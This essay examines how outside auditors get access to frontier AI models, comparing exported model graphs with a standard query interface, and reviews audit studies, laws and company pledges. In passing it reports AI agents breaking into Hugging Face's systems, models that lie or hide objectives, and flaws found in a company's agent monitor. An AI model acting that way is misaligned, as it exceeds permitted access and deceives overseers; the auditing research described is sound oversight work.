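Developers of the most advanced AI models are unlikely to volunteer a common graph, because it would reveal how they design their models, and no law or pledge seems to require one. Auditors could use a graph for some specific checks, but their recent work has mostly relied on test results, internal documents and interviews. They could answer more of their questions with a standard set of requests sent to a model inside the developer's own software, which would also reveal less about the design.

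### What auditors receive today

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds the scores for possible next tokens, some hidden values, and the ability to fine-tune the model on chosen data. With white-box access, an evaluator can also change hidden values, calculate gradients and fine-tune towards any objective.

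Queries alone can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Token scores help because they show how likely an answer is even when the model doesn't give it.

In 2024, researchers were already debating how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated an audit as a statistical test and regarded black-box access as the minimum. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because it does not reliably reveal back doors.

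Recent audits combine several kinds of evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses an Anthropic report that relies on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found new vulnerabilities.

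The company under review usually sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, among other things, complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

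In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions, which METR can challenge in public. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that model architecture remains off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact. A graph without weights consists mostly of architecture, so even auditors with employee-level access may be unable to read one, or to publish what they find in it.

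*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Assurance | Length | Access to models | What an audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries, token scores, safety filters switched off | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
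| Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | Compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

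In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered limited assurance achievable and very high assurance infeasible. They recommended moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Which questions need a model's internal values

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps with different audit questions. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it received, and the probe's size.

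One task, which used 1,650 small classifiers, was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas access to internal values cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.

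The small two-layer network shows why the first layer can help. Suppose an auditor asks for the result for (1, 2) and the developer sends the record for (2, 0):

```
                      honest record       substituted record
W1·x                  (−1, 2)             (2, 4)
h3                    (0, 3)              (2, 5)
y                     1·0 + 2·3 = 6       1·2 + 2·5 = 12
```

The last step of the substituted record is correct arithmetic, so an auditor who knew only W2 and h3 would find nothing wrong. The mismatch with the question appears in the first row. An auditor with the full graph and weights could run the network on (1, 2) and get 6, so they wouldn't need any of these records.

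For the third task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Without hidden values, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With values from the hidden layer closest to the output, 100 transcripts were enough to score 0.92, and 3,000 raised the score to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though Mistral, one of the four models, kept gaining from deeper layers.

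More access doesn't guarantee a reliable audit. These lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. In the training examples, a system prompt had told the models to deceive, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction.

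Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one team of auditors had a model's weights and training data and another could only query the model. Only the first team discovered the model's hidden objective. Neither that team nor the lie detectors needed a common format, because researchers can read weights and hidden values in the framework the developer already uses.

### Laws and pledges

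The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, the architecture, the number of weights and the training process. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can request access through an API (an interface for programs) or other technical means, including source code. Developers must document the format of a model's inputs and outputs, but the Act doesn't prescribe a format for the model itself, so a written description of the architecture could be enough.

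The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week.

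Illinois has gone further on audits. From 2028, large developers of advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. An auditor could argue that these include a graph, but the argument would often be weak. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not what its models can do. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see unredacted audit reports.

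In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Leaders of several AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

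None of these laws and pledges appears to name a model format. The closest is an Illinois rule that requires developers to publish certain summaries, including summaries of their risk assessments, in machine-readable form. These summaries describe tests and results, so a program could read them without getting any information about the model's operations.

There also doesn't seem to be a prominent proposal for a common representation designed for oversight. The SONNX profile comes close, but it is meant to help engineers implement models in safety-critical products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have good tools for inspecting logs and records of a model's lineage. Their outline of the four levels lists weights, logs and hardware evidence but doesn't specify a format for the model.

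### What auditors would gain

The main benefit would be reusable tools. Küchler and colleagues could check 1,680 models for leaks between users with one program because all the models were ONNX files. An auditor who has to rewrite such a program for each company will probably run fewer checks, especially during a three-week engagement.

Results would also be easier to compare. If two companies report how much computation their models need per token, one may count attention's comparisons between tokens while the other leaves them out. An auditor could avoid this by running the same counting program on both models' graphs. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible where possible, for similar reasons.

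Auditors would also depend less on the developer's software. If an auditor uses the developer's internal tools, a bug in them can affect both the developer's tests and the audit. With an exported graph and its weights, the auditor can run the model in a separate runtime and check whether the results differ.

A common format could also draw auditors towards the wrong evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". A company might provide a complete graph of its public model while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. Auditors could then describe the graph correctly and still give a misleading picture of the company.

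### Why developers would resist

A graph shows the number of layers, their width, the type of attention and any unusual operators. Competitors couldn't run the model without the weights, but they could copy its design. Charnock and colleagues also mention that an evaluator who works for several companies might inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. A common format would help auditors by making designs easier to compare, but this would also worry developers.

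Token scores can already leak some of this information. Suppose a model calculates scores for 200,000 possible tokens from 4,096 hidden numbers. The lists of scores can then vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, so someone who collects more than 4,096 complete lists can count those directions and work out the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Carlini and colleagues that used token scores to recover such details from commercial models. An exported graph would reveal these details immediately, along with much that the scores don't show.

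Theft of the weights would do more damage, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Attackers may also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

Conversion takes money and staff time. Many developers of large models run them only on their own servers and have little commercial reason to export them. Fine-tuned versions of a model usually share its graph, so a developer could convert each architecture once and then supply different weights, which might reduce the work. Somebody would still have to test each conversion. Companies that sell small models for Windows PCs may already have ONNX files, so they could meet an auditor's request with little extra expense or work.

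New operators are a lasting problem. Attention took about eight years to enter ONNX's default set, and a company with a new kind of attention can't wait that long before an audit. It would have to write the operation out in smaller steps, which would be slow to run, or use a custom operator that the auditor couldn't see inside.

### Possible compromises

A developer could provide the graph without the weights. An auditor could still take an inventory and search for leaks between users, but could not study what the model has learned. Withholding the weights would protect them, but the graph would still reveal the model's design. The graph would also be much faster to steal than the weights. If a company limited outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, while stealing a 5-megabyte graph would take about seven minutes.

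Auditors could also inspect the model on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues describe similar practices in company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential files in a controlled environment. An auditor could install a tested program on the developer's computers, run it on the graph and weights, and take away only the results. This protects the weights and the design, but the developer must still agree to let the auditor see the design. METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests that some developers won't agree to that even on site.

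A narrow audit profile would reduce the conversion work. It could allow a short list of standard operators and require a function body for anything else. A profile for taking inventories or finding leaks wouldn't need to specify rounding, so it could be ready much sooner than SONNX, which aims at exact definitions. Developers could also put secret parts inside sealed nodes, but an auditor looking for leaks would then have to trust the developer's claim that those nodes keep users' data separate. If the secret part were the attention mechanism, the sealed nodes would cover much of every layer.

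### A standard interface to the developer's software

Instead of exporting the model, a developer could leave it where it is and answer a fixed set of requests. They might look like this:

```
query    prompt                                 -> answer
score    prompt, possible answer                -> probability
read     prompt, place in the model             -> hidden values
change   prompt, place in the model, new values -> answer
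```

Each developer would write an adapter that connects these requests to its own code, as TransformerLens does for open models. Auditors could then reuse their tools across companies, and developers could keep their fast kernels and custom operators. Charnock and colleagues note that an API can offer some grey-box and white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. NDIF already works similarly for open models.

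The interface could also hide much of the architecture. When Goyal and colleagues tested language models, they specified layers by depth, such as 97% of the way through the network. They averaged the hidden values over each answer and reduced them to 256 numbers, and their probes still reached 0.98 on familiar lies. A developer who returned values in this form wouldn't have to disclose the number of layers or their width. But the auditor would lose detail and couldn't use the reduced values for precise patching experiments.

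The main weakness is that the developer's software produces every answer. A dishonest developer could recognise an auditor's requests and send them to a safer model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100s, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such environments require all parties to be online at the same time.

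| | Common graph | Standard interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reveals | The architecture, and the weights if included | Only the values it returns |
| What the developer has to build | A tested export for each architecture | An adapter for each architecture and a secure environment |
| Can auditors test behaviour? | Only with the weights and a suitable runtime | Yes |
| Can auditors read hidden values? | Only with the weights | Yes, where the interface allows it |
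| Can auditors prove a claim about all inputs? | Yes, for some small models | No |
| Can auditors recalculate an answer independently? | Yes, with the weights | No |
| Does it cover training and company decisions? | No | No |

For large language models, the interface looks more useful than a graph with weights, because it suits the tests auditors already run and nobody can yet prove much about such models from their graphs. For a small model in a medical device or a valve controller, the graph with weights is more valuable, because an auditor may be able to prove that the model stays within a safety limit, and the developer has less reason to fear theft.

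Auditors could also use the graph and the interface together. A mistake in the interface's adapter could make "97% depth" refer to the wrong tensor. An auditor who could read the graph on the developer's premises, even briefly and without taking a copy, could check where each address points before relying on the values.
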